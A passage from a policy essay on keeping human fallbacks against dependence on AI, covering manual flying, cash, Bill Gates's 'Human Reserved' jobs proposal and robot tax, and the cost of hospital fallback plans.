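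Airlines can maintain a fallback without a second network, because the pilots are already in the cockpit. The 2013 American guidance on manual flying costs airlines little to follow but is easy to ignore when schedules are tight. It may also preserve the wrong skill, since the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study were weaker at navigation than at handling the aircraft.

| Fallback | Main cost | How it could fail when people need it |
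|---|---|---|
| Cash | Machines, transport and counting | Cash machines and tills need electricity |
| Offline card payments | Unpaid purchases | Terminals run out of power |
| Paper public services | Staff, postage and duplicate records | The delivery network has shrunk |
| Manual flying | Training time | Pilots have practised handling but not navigation |

### Reserving work for people

In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) makes a much larger proposal, that societies leave some work to people even when machines could do it. He calls this work "Human Reserved". Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs* reports his comparison with nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to because "the loss would be too great". His reasons are mostly about income and dignity. He doubts that a 55-year-old construction worker would find a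 new career in elder care fulfilling, and he thinks a robot should never tell a patient that an illness is incurable.

In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates describes reserving some jobs for people permanently and others temporarily, for workers who can't realistically change careers. He would not ban AI from education or health care, where professionals in protected jobs could use it to get more done.

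These forms would differ a great deal as fallbacks, a purpose Gates did not design them for. Permanent reservation would keep a skill in use, while temporary protection would keep it only until the last protected worker retired. A doctor who stays in charge but relies on AI all day keeps the job but may still lose the skill. Childcare and jury service, two of the examples Gates gave Axios, are not the functions that would be hardest to recover. A country that wanted to be able to scale back AI might do better to reserve part of the work in each critical function for people, such as a few hospitals' bed planning or a tenth of a bank's fraud checks.

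The cost depends on how much work a society reserves for people. Suppose an economy has 100 units of work, each of which costs 2 when people do it and 1 when AI does it. Full automation would cost 100. Reserving 40 percent for people would raise that to 140, still well below the 200 it would cost without AI. Gates told Axios that 40 percent of jobs was the most he could imagine reserving, in an extreme version and only at first. He accepts "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed, but reserving that share would make the work in this example cost 40 percent more than full automation.

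He also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, because employers pay tax on wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once. In his example, a $10-an-hour robot replaces a $20-an-hour worker, so a tax would have to double the robot's cost to close the gap. Gates expects his tax only to slow the change a little and raise money for retraining, so on its own it would not preserve many fallbacks.

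The journalist Mohamed Chebaro calls the proposal "bizarre" because, he says, markets and competition don't work this way. But markets already operate with many reserved jobs. In most countries, for example, only a qualified pharmacist may do certain work, however well someone else could do it. Chebaro also presents 40 percent as the plan, though Gates gave it as an upper limit. His point about foreign rivals is stronger. A country can reserve jury service without losing trade, but if it reserves factory work, its customers can buy from a country that uses robots. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Билл Гейтс предложил создать «заповедник человеческого труда»*, Gates leaves open how countries would enforce the rules or trade with each other when their rules differ. Gates also says he would support a realistic plan for slowing AI worldwide but thinks competition rules it out.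 The same competition would make it hard to reserve jobs in any industry that exports.

### When the fallback adds complexity

Every fallback described here adds something that people must maintain, such as a cash network or a second set of records. A society worried about too much complexity would be adding more, which among Tainter's strategies counts as accepting and paying the cost. Having a fallback might also make an institution feel safe enough to rely more heavily on AI, which would make the fallback harder to maintain.

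That objection isn't decisive, because insurance costs money even in years when nobody claims on it. In the earlier example, a society that withdrew its AI and took ten years to shrink fell short of its old net benefit by a total of about 220. A fallback that halves that loss and costs 5 a year is worth having only if the chance of a withdrawal is above about 4.5 percent a year.

Diminishing returns also apply to fallbacks. A hospital could start by printing each ward's drug list every night, which costs almost nothing and would prevent the worst confusion in an outage. It might then pay a few pharmacists to keep checking prescriptions by hand. A contract with a second AI supplier that shares no infrastructure with the first would cost far more and wouldn't help if the hospital had to stop using AI altogether.

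A fallback also doesn't have to match the system it replaces. The hospital could plan to check only the most dangerous drugs by hand and postpone routine operations until it had hired more staff. That would take fewer pharmacists than running the full service by hand, but the hospital would have to decide beforehand which patients could wait, and rehearse the plan often enough to find out whether it works.
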